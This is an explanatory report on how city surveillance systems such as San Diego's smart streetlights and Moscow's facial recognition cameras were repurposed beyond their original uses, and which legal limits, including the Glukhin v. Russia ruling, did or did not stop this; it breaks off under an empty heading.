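# How city AI systems drift into surveillance uses nobody authorized, and which legal limits have stopped it

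## City AI systems and what counts as an unauthorized change of use

Function creep is the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond its original one, without an open decision to change it. Cities are prone to it because a camera installed for traffic, crime control or an epidemic can usually be used for other things. In December 2016 San Diego's council approved energy-saving streetlights with built-in sensors. City officials had presented the sensors as a way to study traffic and pedestrian flow, the local news site Voice of San Diego reported. In August 2018 the police asked for the lights' video after a homicide, and by January 2020 they had requested footage in more than 200 investigations, according to the San Diego City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020).

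Repurposing is a wider term that covers any use of a system or its data for a purpose other than the original one, whether or not anyone approved it. Lawmakers try to control it in several ways. Purpose limitation bars whoever collects data for a stated purpose from using it for an incompatible one. A retention period sets how long an agency can keep data before deleting it, and a sunset term ends a program or legal power on a set date unless someone renews it. An audit log records who searched a system, when, what they searched for and the reason they gave. Some American cities also have a surveillance ordinance, a local law that requires the elected council to approve surveillance technology and the rules for its use. Many places have these controls on paper, but it is harder to establish whether they have stopped a use that somebody wanted, and the answer depends on what the system could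 do and who had authorized what.

### The parts of a city system

A city AI system has sensors, stored data, software that analyzes the data, users, and a legal basis. All five are easy to distinguish in San Diego's streetlights. The lights had cameras, microphones, and pressure and temperature sensors. The cameras recorded around the clock, and each light kept its video for five days before overwriting it. Every five minutes, the light also converted its sensor readings into coded data describing, for example, the size, direction, and speed of a passing vehicle. It sent this data to the city's cloud storage, which kept it indefinitely.

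Two companies supplied the software. GE Current, then a General Electric subsidiary, worked out traffic and parking patterns from the code, and Genetec pulled stored video off the lights when the police asked for it. Planners and outside app developers could use the code, but only officers authorized by the police chief could get the video. The legal basis was the council's 2016 ordinance and contract, and later a procedure that the police department wrote for itself in March 2019.

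Changing only one of these parts can give the whole system a new use. Portland, Oregon, ran the same GE hardware and software, but only as a planning tool, and kept no video. The difference between its traffic counter and an archive that detectives could search was largely a storage setting.

The legal basis is often the weakest part, since many cities set surveillance policy through purchases. *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016) describes a Seattle council that approved a police drone without realizing it, and an Oakland council that spent two minutes reviewing a center to network all of the city's existing surveillance equipment. Free equipment can get even less review. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in February 2026 that vendors, federal agencies and wealthy donors bypass local oversight by giving police free tools.

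### Why pilots have thinner rules

Review procedures tend to apply to purchases and permanent programs. A pilot is small and costs little or nothing, and officials can say they are only testing equipment, which lets them put off questions about policing until they decide to keep it.

In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, put body cameras with face recognition on 50 officers. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, said the police needed her approval first. The police replied that they had to submit a privacy impact assessment but did not have to wait for her approval at the trial stage. The city's police commission had looked at the project that September and had not objected because it was only a proof of concept, its chair said in a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed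 as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Even so, the system sent possible matches to trained officers for review during the trial.

San Diego's police took a similar view of a different product, even though the city by then had a surveillance ordinance. They signed a one-year pilot of Flock Nova, a platform that combines video, 911 calls, police records and data from license plate readers. These readers are cameras that record passing vehicles' plates, with the time and place, in a searchable database. The department considered the pilot exempt from the city's surveillance review, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

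Trials also tend to continue past their planned end. New York City began using ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, as a two-year, $1.5 million demonstration in 2014, and further contracts followed. Gothamist's *Policy change allows NYC to fund pilot programs with little oversight* covers a lawsuit that cites this history against looser city rules on funding pilots. One defender of the looser rules told Gothamist that the city could deal with corruption after the fact rather than restrict its buyers at the start. That may be reasonable for money, which a city can sometimes recover, but it works less well for surveillance, because by the time anyone reviews the pilot, the sensors are up and the police are used to them.

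### What function creep means

In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a data-processing system, which is roughly what the system is supposed to do. A change is transformative when the system starts doing a different kind of thing. A streetlight that counts a thousand cars instead of a hundred is doing more of its old job, but San Diego's streetlights took on a new one when they followed a murder suspect for ten blocks, until he took off his mask. The change is imperceptible when each step looks like a little more of the same. That makes it contestable, because people who never heard that the system had changed in kind can fairly ask for the debate they missed.

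Innovation also takes systems beyond their original purposes. In the working-paper version, *The Concept of Function Creep*, Koops distinguishes creep by arguing that it worries people both because of the change itself and because the change isn't acknowledged as one that needs discussion. On this account, a city that openly debates a new camera use and then adopts it has innovated, even if half its residents oppose the result. Koops also argues that people who call a change "creep" are claiming that an apparently smooth development has a break in it and demanding that others discuss the break, but they aren't necessarily saying that the new use is bad.

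In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, the AI ethics researcher Arif Kornweitz objects to the idea that algorithmic systems slip away from their purpose, because engineers build them to be repurposed. Software that recognizes faces at a factory gate will also recognize them in a shopping center, and that flexibility is much of what the customer pays for. New functions are therefore normal for such systems. Calling them "creep" suggests that somebody had control and briefly lost it, and draws attention away from who set the original purpose and whom it protected.

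Kornweitz adds that harm can occur before a system's function changes. The World Food Programme keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid. When it announced a partnership with the American data firm Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared reprisals from the Assad government, although Palantir had no access to personal data. Repurposing is also not always harmful. Researchers inferred patients' race from a health-risk algorithm's data, a use its designers had not provided for, and found that the algorithm rated black patients healthier than equally sick white patients.

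Kornweitz's objection weakens accounts that treat creep as a technical fault. It is less of a problem for Koops, whose definition depends on whether people acknowledged the change, because a change can be routine without anyone having decided on it. Kornweitz also says that believing in control by design makes creep possible. Portland is a difficult case for that argument, because a design choice there ruled out searches of stored video for as long as the city kept to it.

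*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) points out a different gap in Koops's concept of creep, which describes one function expanding outward. Some systems have two functions from the beginning, such as support and control in welfare offices, and the balance between them changes over time. San Diego's 2016 ordinance named traffic control, parking and public safety together. One could describe what followed as public safety overtaking the other two.

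Naarttijärvi, in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), separates three developments that people often treat as one. The examples are Swedish national laws, but the distinctions also apply to cities. Function creep in the strict sense extends surveillance to more people and more kinds of conduct. In the 1970s, Sweden allowed preventive phone tapping of foreigners it wanted to deport as members of terrorist organizations but could not. This usually affected no more than three people a year. Committees in the late 1980s refused to go further, but in 2007 the government did, citing the old law as proof that the step was not new.

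When a technology's capabilities (Naarttijärvi calls them "affordances") change, surveillance can deepen even if the law stays the same. Swedish legislators reused the same privacy analysis of phone metadata, almost word for word, while that metadata grew from a list of numbers dialed on a landline into a minute-by-minute record of a phone's location. City software can gain capabilities even without an upgrade. *Emergent AI Surveillance* (2025) considers police software for finding objects in footage that, through its training, also learns to single out individual people, though nobody designed it to.

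In a safeguard rollback, the purpose stays the same but the limits around it weaken. Sweden's 2007 law required particular reasons to assume that a specific person would commit a serious crime. Investigators found that standard hard to meet, so in 2015 legislators replaced it with a "significant risk", and lowered it further for people tied to a dangerous organization. An official defending such a change can truthfully say that the purpose has not changed. This affects the choice of remedy, because a purpose limit may catch a widening of scope, but it does little to restrict more capable software and nothing to prevent the repeal of another safeguard.

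### Four situations, and what "unauthorized" means in each

A new use can fall into one of four legal situations. In the first, no rule addresses it. San Diego's police, for example, began requesting streetlight video in August 2018 but had no written procedure for it until March 2019. Such a use is unauthorized only in the sense that nobody had given permission for it. Whether it is also unlawful depends on the legal system, since some require an agency to have a legal basis for each use of data and others let it do whatever no rule forbids.

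A broad rule may already allow a new use, so nobody has to decide whether to permit it. The words "public safety" in San Diego's ordinance can support this reading of the same events. *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance* (Goodman and Paul, 2020) describes the case as technology creep and also as the opposite, because the likelihood of police use was in the contract from the start. Kornweitz makes a related point about Europe, where the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies can override purpose limitation. In this situation the use is legally authorized, but it is still unauthorized in a political sense because no accountable person or body considered and approved that particular use.

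A use is unauthorized in the full legal sense only when a rule forbids it and somebody breaks that rule. In 2022, New Orleans passed an ordinance that limited police use of face recognition to investigations of violent crime. Police nevertheless relied on Project NOLA, a private camera network whose software constantly looked for wanted people and sent officers a possible match's name and location through an app (ASIS International, *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*). This is live facial recognition, in which software compares every face passing a camera, in real time, with a watchlist of people who trigger an alert. Retrospective facial recognition searches stored images for a face after the event. The department suspended the practice after the *Washington Post* exposed it in 2025, but *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley,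 2026), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that it continued.

Finally, the authorities can rewrite the rule to allow the use. San Diego's 2019 police procedure barred plate readers from the streetlights, but in August 2023 the council approved cameras and plate readers on 500 of them despite the objections of privacy activists, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). The vote authorized the use from then on, but not anything that had happened earlier. Because the council voted openly, Koops's definition hardly applies. Not all rule changes are so public, and the Swedish rollbacks were technical enough that few people noticed them.

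### When a safeguard has prevented repurposing

A safeguard has prevented repurposing only if someone wanted the new use, the system could do it, and there is a record of the safeguard blocking it. Each condition rules out cases that would otherwise look like successes.

Portland's lights stored no video, so detectives had none to search. But San Diego's City Attorney's Office, which describes the arrangement, mentions no Portland detective who asked for video. Without a request, the case shows only that the use was impossible, not that the setting held up under pressure. In 2010 San Diego's police did want live feeds from public and private cameras all over the city, but they got very little because the video software did not work with their own system, not because of any safeguard. (Capability here means what the system could do without the safeguard. Otherwise early deletion, which works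 by removing the data, could never pass the test.) Flock Nova fails the last condition. San Diego's police say they never used it and no longer plan to, but they also held that the city's review did not apply, so the outcome can't be attributed to the review.

Some outcomes that fall short of prevention are easily mistaken for it. A safeguard may reveal misuse after it has happened, and the discovery may end it. San Diego switched off its smart streetlights in 2020, by which time police had used their data to help investigate more than 400 crimes, according to the City of San Diego's *SDPD receives City Council approval to use smart streetlight* (2023). The shutdown stopped further searches but did not prevent the earlier ones. Disclosure does even less, since a published contract or search log only informs people who may then act. If a council later legalizes the use, as San Diego's did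 in 2023, any earlier block only delayed it, though the delay may still be worthwhile.

The condition about records also helps to identify symbolic safeguards, which Sania, Ziosi and Barez define in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) as accountability processes without meaningful enforcement. They compared six systems, including Russia's Sfera, Flock's plate readers in the United States and British police vans with live facial recognition, and found gaps in oversight under both democratic and autocratic governments. One recurring weakness was that users did not follow the procedures meant to keep a human in control.

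This strict test will miss some real successes. If an officer decides against a search because it would be logged, nothing records that decision. A lack of recorded blocks is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard meant to deter misuse has failed. It is stronger evidence of failure by councils, courts and regulators, because their refusals usually produce a vote, an order or a letter.

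## Moscow's cameras: from crime to quarantine, protest and the draft

Moscow began connecting its street cameras to face recognition software in 2017, to catch criminals. Within five years the authorities had also used the cameras to check on people in quarantine, find protesters and track down men avoiding the army. Officials announced some of these uses. Others came to light mainly through people the police detained, because Russian law does not require officers to record that they used facial recognition. The evidence is therefore uneven, and several common claims about the network rest on inference.

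### How the network grew

In September 2017 Moscow connected more than 3,000 cameras to a live facial recognition system, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a case about a protester there. OVD-Info's *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022) reports that the city's Department of Information Technologies developed the system and that the mayor's office called it one of the largest in the world. OVD-Info is a Russian group that monitors political arrests and helps detainees in court.

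Counts of Moscow's cameras differ because sources count different things. Reuters' *Facial recognition helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of U.S. tech* (2023) reports that the network had 160,000 cameras in 2017, with facial recognition on only the first 3,000 or so. The Court, citing a May 2017 notice on the mayor's website, gives a total of just over 3,500. OVD-Info cites the same notice for 3,500 cameras connected to the city's central video store, more than 1,600 of them at the entrances to apartment buildings. The smaller figure probably covers only a batch of new connections, since the network could hardly have grown from 3,500 cameras to 160,000 in a few months.

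The authorities tested facial recognition on a large scale during the 2018 soccer World Cup. Sergei Chemezov, head of the state corporation Rostec, later said that about 500 cameras, some of them in stadiums and the metro, had helped police detain about 180 people in several cities. That spring the city also installed facial recognition cameras in the metro. Their legal basis was an April 2017 federal decree on transport security, which required the most sensitive stations to have video systems that could identify "target persons" at checkpoints. Stations had to store the data for at least thirty days, whereas retention rules usually set a maximum. The decree gave access to the police, the transport inspectorate and the Federal Security Service, the domestic intelligence agency.

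According to the mayor, the city tested live facial recognition in 2019. Large-scale use began in early 2020, and by September 1, 2020, all of Moscow's roughly 175,000 cameras had it. If Reuters' total for 2017 is right, the network grew by less than 10% in the three years to 2020, while the number of cameras with facial recognition grew more than fiftyfold. Most of the cameras were already recording on the street, and the city changed the software behind them. By 2022 the network had more than 220,000 cameras.

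Police needed no new law to move from one use to the next. The Personal Data Protection Act requires a person's written consent to process biometric data, such as a face scan, but it exempts the administration of justice, defense, security, counterterrorism, transport security, anti-corruption work and police investigation. The Police Act lets officers demand data from city agencies, free of charge, for any criminal or administrative offense. Administrative offenses are minor breaches that Russian law does not class as crimes, and they include most violations of protest rules. In 2020 a federal law made Moscow the site of a five-year AI experiment, but the police already had these powers. Most of what followed is therefore among the cases where a broad rule allowed a new use before anyone had considered it.

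### Quarantine

In February 2020 Moscow told travelers arriving from China to isolate at home for two weeks and used the cameras to check whether they went out. This required a software change but no new cameras. By mid-March police claimed to have used the cameras to catch about 200 people breaking quarantine. They had a reason to publicize the figure, since people who expect to be caught may stay indoors.

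Within about two years, the Moscow authorities used the same video search tool for ordinary policing, enforcing epidemic rules and punishing protesters. The tool, PARSIV, is a city software module that automatically indexes recorded video. In an account of their work in 2019, Moscow police reported that it cut the time needed to search archived video and let officers identify people on the cameras at apartment entrances. OVD-Info found references to PARSIV in 2020 court rulings on breaches of sanitary rules, and later in a protester's case file and seven more court rulings about protests.

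In April the city added Social Monitoring, a phone app for people isolating at home with Covid-19 or its symptoms. The app tracked the phone's location, asked for selfies at unpredictable times, and could automatically fine users who missed a request. Some people were fined although they had never left home, because they had been asleep or too ill to respond. In June 2020 the mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, promised to destroy the data from the app and from the digital passes that residents had needed to travel around the city. But the city kept using the app in later waves of the epidemic, and so kept collecting the same kind of data. The promise also did not cover the city's cameras, all of which had live facial recognition three months later.

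### Searches for sale

Some people with access to the camera system sold that access. In December 2019 the journalist Andrei Kaganskikh reported that sellers on online forums were offering access to Moscow's cameras and facial recognition searches. The following year Anna Kuznetsova, a volunteer with the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, answered such an offer, paying 16,000 rubles (about $200) and sending photographs of herself. She received a list of the addresses where cameras had picked her up over the previous month, with times. Two police officers came under investigation.

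This is the plainest example in Moscow of a use that a rule forbade, since neither transport security nor the administration of justice can be read to cover a private sale. Kuznetsova learned of the search only because she had ordered it. The sale required only what the police already had for their own work. The same search can trace a burglar for a detective or a former wife for a stalker, and the system cannot tell from the photograph who requested it.

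### Protesters

Police were using the cameras against protesters before the epidemic. The arrest at the center of the Strasbourg case took place in August 2019, half a year before the quarantine checks. That September, people attending an opposition rally in Moscow had to pass through metal detectors fitted with cameras at eye level. The activist Alyona Popova had already lost a lawsuit over facial recognition at her own one-person protest. She and the opposition politician Vladimir Milov sued over the rally. A Moscow court dismissed their case in March 2020, and they took it to the European Court of Human Rights.

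Moscow police began using the cameras against protesters on a mass scale in 2021. On April 21, supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny rallied across Russia, and in Moscow the police mostly left them alone. Over the following week, officers detained more than a hundred people in the city. They woke Artem Pugachev, a student, in his dormitory four days after the rally, and a court jailed him for ten days. He first saw the evidence at the hearing, a recording from an ordinary city camera of a passing crowd that froze as he turned his face toward the lens.

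OVD-Info counted at least 454 such after-the-fact detentions in Russia in 2021, 363 of them after the April rally. The group inferred the role of facial recognition in these detentions. Police had long used video to prosecute organizers and well-known activists, whom officers could recognize by sight. In 2021 they used footage of crowds to find, within days, hundreds of people with no public profile. Social media, informers or detective work could explain some of these cases but are unlikely to explain so many at once.

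Of the people who contacted OVD-Info about the April rally, 164, including 136 in Moscow, said police or judges had told them that photographs or video were used as evidence. But the group found only six trial court decisions from 2021 under the article on protests that mentioned anything like facial recognition, and in four of them the mention came from the defense. Some files contained indirect signs of its use. A report on Dmitry Ivanov, who ran a student protest channel on Telegram, mentioned PARSIV and gave a 77.87% likelihood that the face in the video was his, although he had worn a medical mask. Sergei Obukhov, a Communist member of parliament, said officers had shown him a phone with a frame of the video beside an old photo of him.

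A score like Ivanov's estimates how similar two images are, and the police have to decide what to do with it. Ekaterina Abashina, a lawyer with Roskomsvoboda, told OVD-Info that no rule specifies how high the score must be to justify further investigation or a charge. Police also used reference photos for a new purpose. In the files that OVD-Info examined, these were pictures that residents had supplied to get passports or social cards. Detainees often suspected that the pictures came from earlier arrests, but only 16 of the 164 people had been photographed at a police station before.

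Reuters reached a similar conclusion from a larger set of records, finding in a review of more than 2,000 Moscow court cases that cameras had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters. *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence*, a graphic published with the investigation, shows that the footage in cases based on surveillance usually came from the Department of Information Technologies. Several files mentioned a facial recognition algorithm directly. Defendants appealed 153 guilty outcomes, and about 90% stood. Judges who ended a case or sent it back to the police often cited procedural errors or weak evidence. The records therefore show that courts used city video to convict protesters on a large scale, but they document the use of recognition software in far fewer cases.

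After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police began detaining people before they could protest. They stopped Alexander Zharov, an activist with earlier protest convictions, in the metro on May 9, June 12 and August 22 of that year. Sergei Pinchuk, a courier fined for standing outside the Kremlin with an anti-war sign, entered the metro on May 9 wearing the colors of the Ukrainian flag. Pinchuk said the officer who stopped him had a handheld device with about ten pictures of him, apparently taken by metro cameras on different dates. Reuters interviewed 29 people police had stopped in Moscow metro stations, and all but one had understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them.

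That is testimony about what officers said, and an officer may name the cameras simply to end an argument. But written records also exist for the preventive detentions. OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023) quotes court files that name Sfera, the metro's recognition system. In one, two officers testified that on August 22, 2022 a Sfera operator had texted them that a woman listed for taking part in a rally had just entered Novoperedelkino station. In another, an officer received an alert about a man at 7:44 p.m. on September 30, and police caught him on the platform at 7:46. According to the file, he had been under surveillance since September 21, the day Russia announced its mobilization. In a letter to a third person, police explained a trip to the police station by saying that Sfera had identified the recipient as a rally participant. Officers gave this person a verbal warning against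 future offenses.

By August 2023 OVD-Info knew of at least 595 cases of facial recognition used against dissenters, including 141 preventive detentions. The figure omits people who never contacted a rights group and depends on what detainees reported and files showed, so it is better read as a minimum than as a total. The 454 detentions from 2021 come from a different count and cannot be added to it.

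The Sfera files also show how far the system's purpose had shifted. In 2021 police searched recordings for people who had attended an unauthorized rally, which Russian law treats as an offense. In 2022 they used a watchlist to stop people who had done nothing at that moment except enter the metro. When detainees asked in court about the lists' legal status, the city's transport department refused to answer, arguing that the lawsuit was a way to get information about security equipment.

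Foreign suppliers had some influence over the network, but it came late. Three Russian companies and one Belarusian company provided the algorithms, and Reuters found that at least three of the four had used Nvidia or Intel chips. Both chipmakers said they had stopped all shipments to Russia in March 2022, after the United States tightened its export rules. The preventive detentions that Zharov and Pinchuk described began two months later, on equipment Moscow already had.

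### Glukhin v. Russia

On August 23, 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for repeated breaches of the protest rules. The figure held a banner about the case. The next day the metro police's anti-extremism unit found pictures of the ride on a public Telegram channel. Nothing in them gave Glukhin's name, but within two days the unit had identified him and found his address. The unit reported using "operational-search activities", the Russian term for police detective work, without specifying which ones. On August 30 officers went to his home while he was out. About an hour later police arrested him at a metro station, and he said they told him the metro's cameras had recognized him.

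Glukhin faced an administrative charge. A person protesting alone in Russia does not have to notify the authorities unless the protest involves a "quickly (de)assembled object". The trial court decided that his cardboard figure with a prop was one and fined him 20,000 rubles, about €283. An appeal court upheld the conviction.

Three days after the arrest, the unit's acting head wrote to the metro requesting twenty minutes of footage from 22 cameras at a single station, saying the police needed it for an inquiry into extremism at approved mass events. That reason did not fit the case, because Glukhin had acted alone and without approval. The police received the footage, watched it and added screenshots to the case file.

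In Strasbourg, Glukhin had to prove that the police had used facial recognition, though no document recorded it. The Court noted that Russian law appeared not to require the police to record such use or to give the person concerned access to a record. It asked the Russian government directly, but the government did not answer. The judges accepted the allegation because of several facts taken together: the police had identified an unnamed man very quickly and offered no other explanation, OVD-Info had documented similar cases, and the government had defended the arrest by citing the decree on identifying "target persons" in the metro. The Court treated that defense as an implicit admission. If the Court was right, the metro's cameras were used to search for a man who, according to the government, was not on any wanted list.

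The one real limit in Russian law was in the Operational-Search Activities Act, which covers criminal offenses. Russia's Constitutional Court ruled in 1998 that police must stop operational-search activities as soon as they learn that an offense is not criminal. Glukhin relied on this in his appeal, but the Moscow court answered that the police had gathered the evidence lawfully under the Police Act. The Strasbourg judges agreed with him that the Operational-Search Activities Act could not justify the search, but they accepted that the administrative code, the Police Act and the metro decree gave the police a legal basis anyway. The limit made no difference because the police could rely on a broader law that had no such limit.

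The judges were most critical of the exemption for biometric data used "in connection with the administration of justice". The government cited no Russian ruling that read the phrase narrowly, so the Court concluded that the exemption seemed to allow facial recognition in connection with any judicial proceedings, including a case over one person's unannounced protest. Russian law did not limit when or for what purposes police could use the technology, or what kinds of people they could target. The government also pointed to no procedure for authorizing a search, storing or using the results, supervising the police, or challenging what they did.

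The Court expressed "strong doubts" that the law was adequate but did not hold that it was inadequate. It assumed in Russia's favor that the police had a legitimate aim, and decided the case on whether their measures were necessary in a democratic society. It found that they were not, because the technology was highly intrusive, the data revealed Glukhin's political opinion, and the offense was minor and peaceful. The Court unanimously found violations of the rights to privacy and free expression, and awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

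The Court expressly declined to decide whether police use of facial recognition is justified in general. It accepted that fighting organized crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification. But it said that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification, and that any use of the technology needs detailed rules and strong safeguards. A government that fully complied with the judgment would have to stop tracking peaceful protesters over paperwork violations, but it could keep all 220,000 cameras and continue using them to look for murderers.

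### Why the ruling changed little in Russia

Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights on September 16, 2022, before the Court ruled. Its government had not communicated with the Court about the case since March of that year. The Court kept jurisdiction over events before Russia left, and Russia remained obliged to carry out judgments about them, but OVD-Info reports that the government refuses to do so.

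Police detained the woman at Novoperedelkino station in August 2022, before the cutoff, so she could still take her complaint to Strasbourg. That option was closed to the man they detained on the other platform two weeks after the cutoff, and to everyone the cameras have flagged since.

By the end of 2022, detainees had filed 18 lawsuits with OVD-Info's help against preventive detentions made through Sfera, and in every case known to the group the trial court refused to find the detention unlawful. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) offers a partial explanation, which is that Russian law does not meaningfully restrict facial recognition, so judges have little to enforce. Glukhin's case suggests that this explanation is incomplete, because he could invoke a rule backed by a Constitutional Court decision and the judges avoided applying it.

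### Draft-age men

In autumn 2022, while Russia was mobilizing men for the war in Ukraine, Moscow police reportedly detained at least seven men after the city's facial recognition system flagged them as draft dodgers. Officers took them to a police station and then to an enlistment office. Some were released because they were not eligible, and at least two received orders to go to the front. Human Rights Watch collected these reports from BBC Russian and Telegram channels.

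In October police stopped the activist Yulia Zhivtsova in the metro because the system had wrongly flagged her as a draftee. She said it had used a picture police took after detaining her at an anti-war protest. If so, a photo taken in policing a protest had put her on a list meant for finding draftees. The police released her but charged her with discrediting the army over a "no to war" tattoo on her palm.

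On April 18, 2023, Moscow's chief enlistment officer, Maxim Loktev, told state media that many conscripts did not live at their registered addresses and that the city's "video monitoring systems" were helping to establish where they did live, according to Meduza's *Moscow chief draft officer says authorities using facial recognition cameras* (2023). This official confirmation is the firmest evidence that the cameras serve the draft, but it covers only the search for addresses, which is less than many accounts of it claim. The evidence that camera alerts also lead to people being caught as they enter the metro comes from detainees and the groups that help them.

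The week before Loktev spoke, President Vladimir Putin signed a law that tightened restrictions on draft evaders and allowed electronic call-up papers (Reuters, *Moscow uses facial recognition cameras to track down draft evaders*, 2023). A lawyer for Peace Plea, a group that helps people avoid the draft, said in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Camera shy* (2025) that since the 2023 changes police have been within their rights to trace conscripts through camera footage, phone bills and health and education databases. Police had apparently been doing so since the previous autumn, before the changes. San Diego's council also approved a use after the fact, but in a public vote on the cameras themselves.

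The search is legal, but not everything that follows it is. Enlistment offices may call men up only by summons, and the medical examination, the draft board and the dispatch to the army may not all take place on one day. Ivan Chuvilyaev of the anti-war group Get Lost told Novaya Gazeta Europe that the real issue, rather than the camera stop, was that men whom police bring in by force can end up in the army the same day. OVD-Info's *Raids, Politically Motivated Cases, and Procedural Violations* (2025) describes a "draft dodgers list" that enlistment offices in Moscow used in autumn 2024. It included men who had ignored their papers that spring and men without deferments. According to Peace Plea, the draft regulations mention no such list. Activists told OVD-Info that police used surveillance cameras to find the men on it.

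That campaign was harsh even apart from the cameras. Get Lost recorded 170 raids, 1.88 times as many as in autumn 2023, and other groups' hotlines received reports of 69 same-day drafts in Moscow alone. Police looked for men in dormitories, on the street and once in a computer gaming club. None of these totals counts facial recognition matches, though they sometimes appear beside stories about the metro cameras as if they did.

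*Russia Tracks Draft Dodgers by Camera* (Kyiv Post, 2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes a young bank worker who avoided the metro for weeks because of the cameras. One evening in late 2024, heavy traffic forced him to take it. At the next station two officers entered his carriage and detained him for draft evasion, and within three days he was in a military unit. The officers had probably received an alert, since they came for him in that carriage at the next stop, but he could not see what was on their screen.

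Observers have disagreed about how common this is. *Conscription quotas and raids*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), reports that police in the spring 2025 draft worked from lists instead of picking people up at random, and that most of the men detained had been identified through cameras. It bases this on a report by groups that support conscripts and an article in Novaya Gazeta Europe. But in April 2025, during that draft, a member of Get Lost's staff told the same newspaper that the group did not know whether the cameras picked out men who had ignored a summons. Both may be right about what they saw, since a man detained in the metro knows that police were looking for him but rarely learns how they found him.

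In October 2025 the Civil Alliance of Russia, a rights group, said that police had detained a 19-year-old client in the metro while he was contesting his draft order. Its head, Oleg Filatchev, said that when a man challenges an order, the enlistment office flags him in government databases as if he were a draft dodger, and the cameras then pick him up. He advised such men to stay out of the metro, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025). The client, reached by phone at the assembly point, said that about 20 men caught in the same way were there with him, according to The Insider's *Facial recognition used in Moscow metro to detain military draft evaders*.

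The claim rests on one organization's account of a process inside government databases, and neither outlet reports a document that confirms it. Muscovites had filed more than 4,400 lawsuits against enlistment offices by the end of 2024, according to figures from the news outlet Cherta that OVD-Info cites. If Filatchev is right, each of those lawsuits could have put the man who filed it on a watchlist, so using the ordinary legal remedy would expose him to detention.

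By late 2026 police were also detaining draft-age men by methods that needed no cameras. The group Get Lost received six complaints about raids between October 13 and 21, 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *В Москве начались облавы на призывников для «экспресс-отправки» в армию* (2026). Officers were stopping young men at metro stations, checking their passports and making them unlock their phones and open the government services portal. Rights groups counted about 50 detentions in Moscow and St. Petersburg that month that they considered unlawful, according to Radio Svoboda's *Схватили в метро и увезли*. On November 7 ten police vans arrived at a park in the Kitai-Gorod neighborhood, and officers took away 150 to 200 people by most estimates. Witnesses said officers were taking "anyone and everyone", and some detainees reported receiving military summonses, according to Meduza's *Moscow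 police call a weekend sweep of hundreds of young people* (2026).

Nothing in these accounts indicates that police used facial recognition. An officer who demands a passport from every young man on a platform has plainly not identified them from a watchlist. The raids do not mean that police have stopped using the cameras, but they are a reason not to attribute every detention in the metro to the software. They also suggest that a ban on facial recognition would have protected only some of the men.

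### Migrants

In the most recent reported use, the Interior Ministry said in August 2026 that police had detained about 140 foreigners in a raid on the Moscow metro, according to Radio Azattyq's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов*. The ministry said the detainees had broken migration law and were on an official register. It described its method only as the "newest" means of searching for foreign citizens and said it was using them in raids for the first time.

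The account of cameras scanning the crowd and picking out people without legal status comes from *Благодаря электронной системе распознавания лиц в московском метро за несколько часов задержали* (2026), an article in the Russian weekly Argumenty Nedeli, which credits a Telegram channel. The weekly adds that the metro's system was once used to find murderers and thieves and is now also used to find illegal migrants. That may well be correct, since a register of people in breach of migration law could serve as a watchlist with little further work if it includes photos. But the ministry's words could equally describe a handheld device that checks documents or fingerprints, so the use of facial recognition in this raid is likely but unproven.

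The city still presents the network as a means of fighting crime. In an August 2026 interview, while leading the ruling party's list in an election campaign, Sobyanin said that facial recognition had helped to find more than 30,000 criminals, and he credited technology with part of the steep fall in car thefts, robberies and burglaries. The report by the state broadcaster Vesti, *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*, uses "detained" in its headline and "criminals" just below it. But Moscow police have also used the cameras to detain people for administrative offenses and people who had committed no offense that day, so the total cannot be taken as a count of crimes solved.

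## How a camera already on the street gets a new use

Moscow repeatedly gave its street cameras new uses by changing the software and the lists of names used with them. Repurposing the cameras seems easy because officials can make both changes from an office.

### From a face to an alert

Live facial recognition works the same way whoever is on the watchlist. The software finds the faces in each frame of video, and a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, often called a template. Engineers train the network on millions of pictures of faces so that two pictures of the same person get similar numbers and pictures of different people get dissimilar ones. The operator has already run a photo of everyone on the watchlist through the same network, so the system has their templates too.

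For every passerby, the software compares the new template with each one on the list and calculates a comparison score, a measure of how alike the two faces are. It keeps the entry with the highest score and sends an alert if that score is above a threshold the operator has chosen. In Moscow the alerts went to a police command center, according to developers interviewed for ABC News' *How Russia is using facial recognition to police its coronavirus lockdown*.

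The software scores a person's template the same way whatever the reason they are on the list, whether they are a murder suspect or a traveler who should be at home. A new use can therefore require only a new list of names with photos. For Moscow's quarantine checks, medics photographed passengers at the airport, and the passengers then went onto a watchlist.

Andrey Khrulev told ABC News in 2020 that a system set up properly from the start "needs 2-3 days to switch it" to quarantine monitoring, and that his engineers only had to adjust the algorithm a little. Khrulev was a manager at Speech Technology Center, which had installed the technology in St. Petersburg and other Russian cities. He was selling these systems, and Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned that repeating Russian claims about them amounted to marketing. But Moscow's quarantine checks began within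 weeks of the large-scale rollout, which fits his estimate reasonably well.

### What a second list costs

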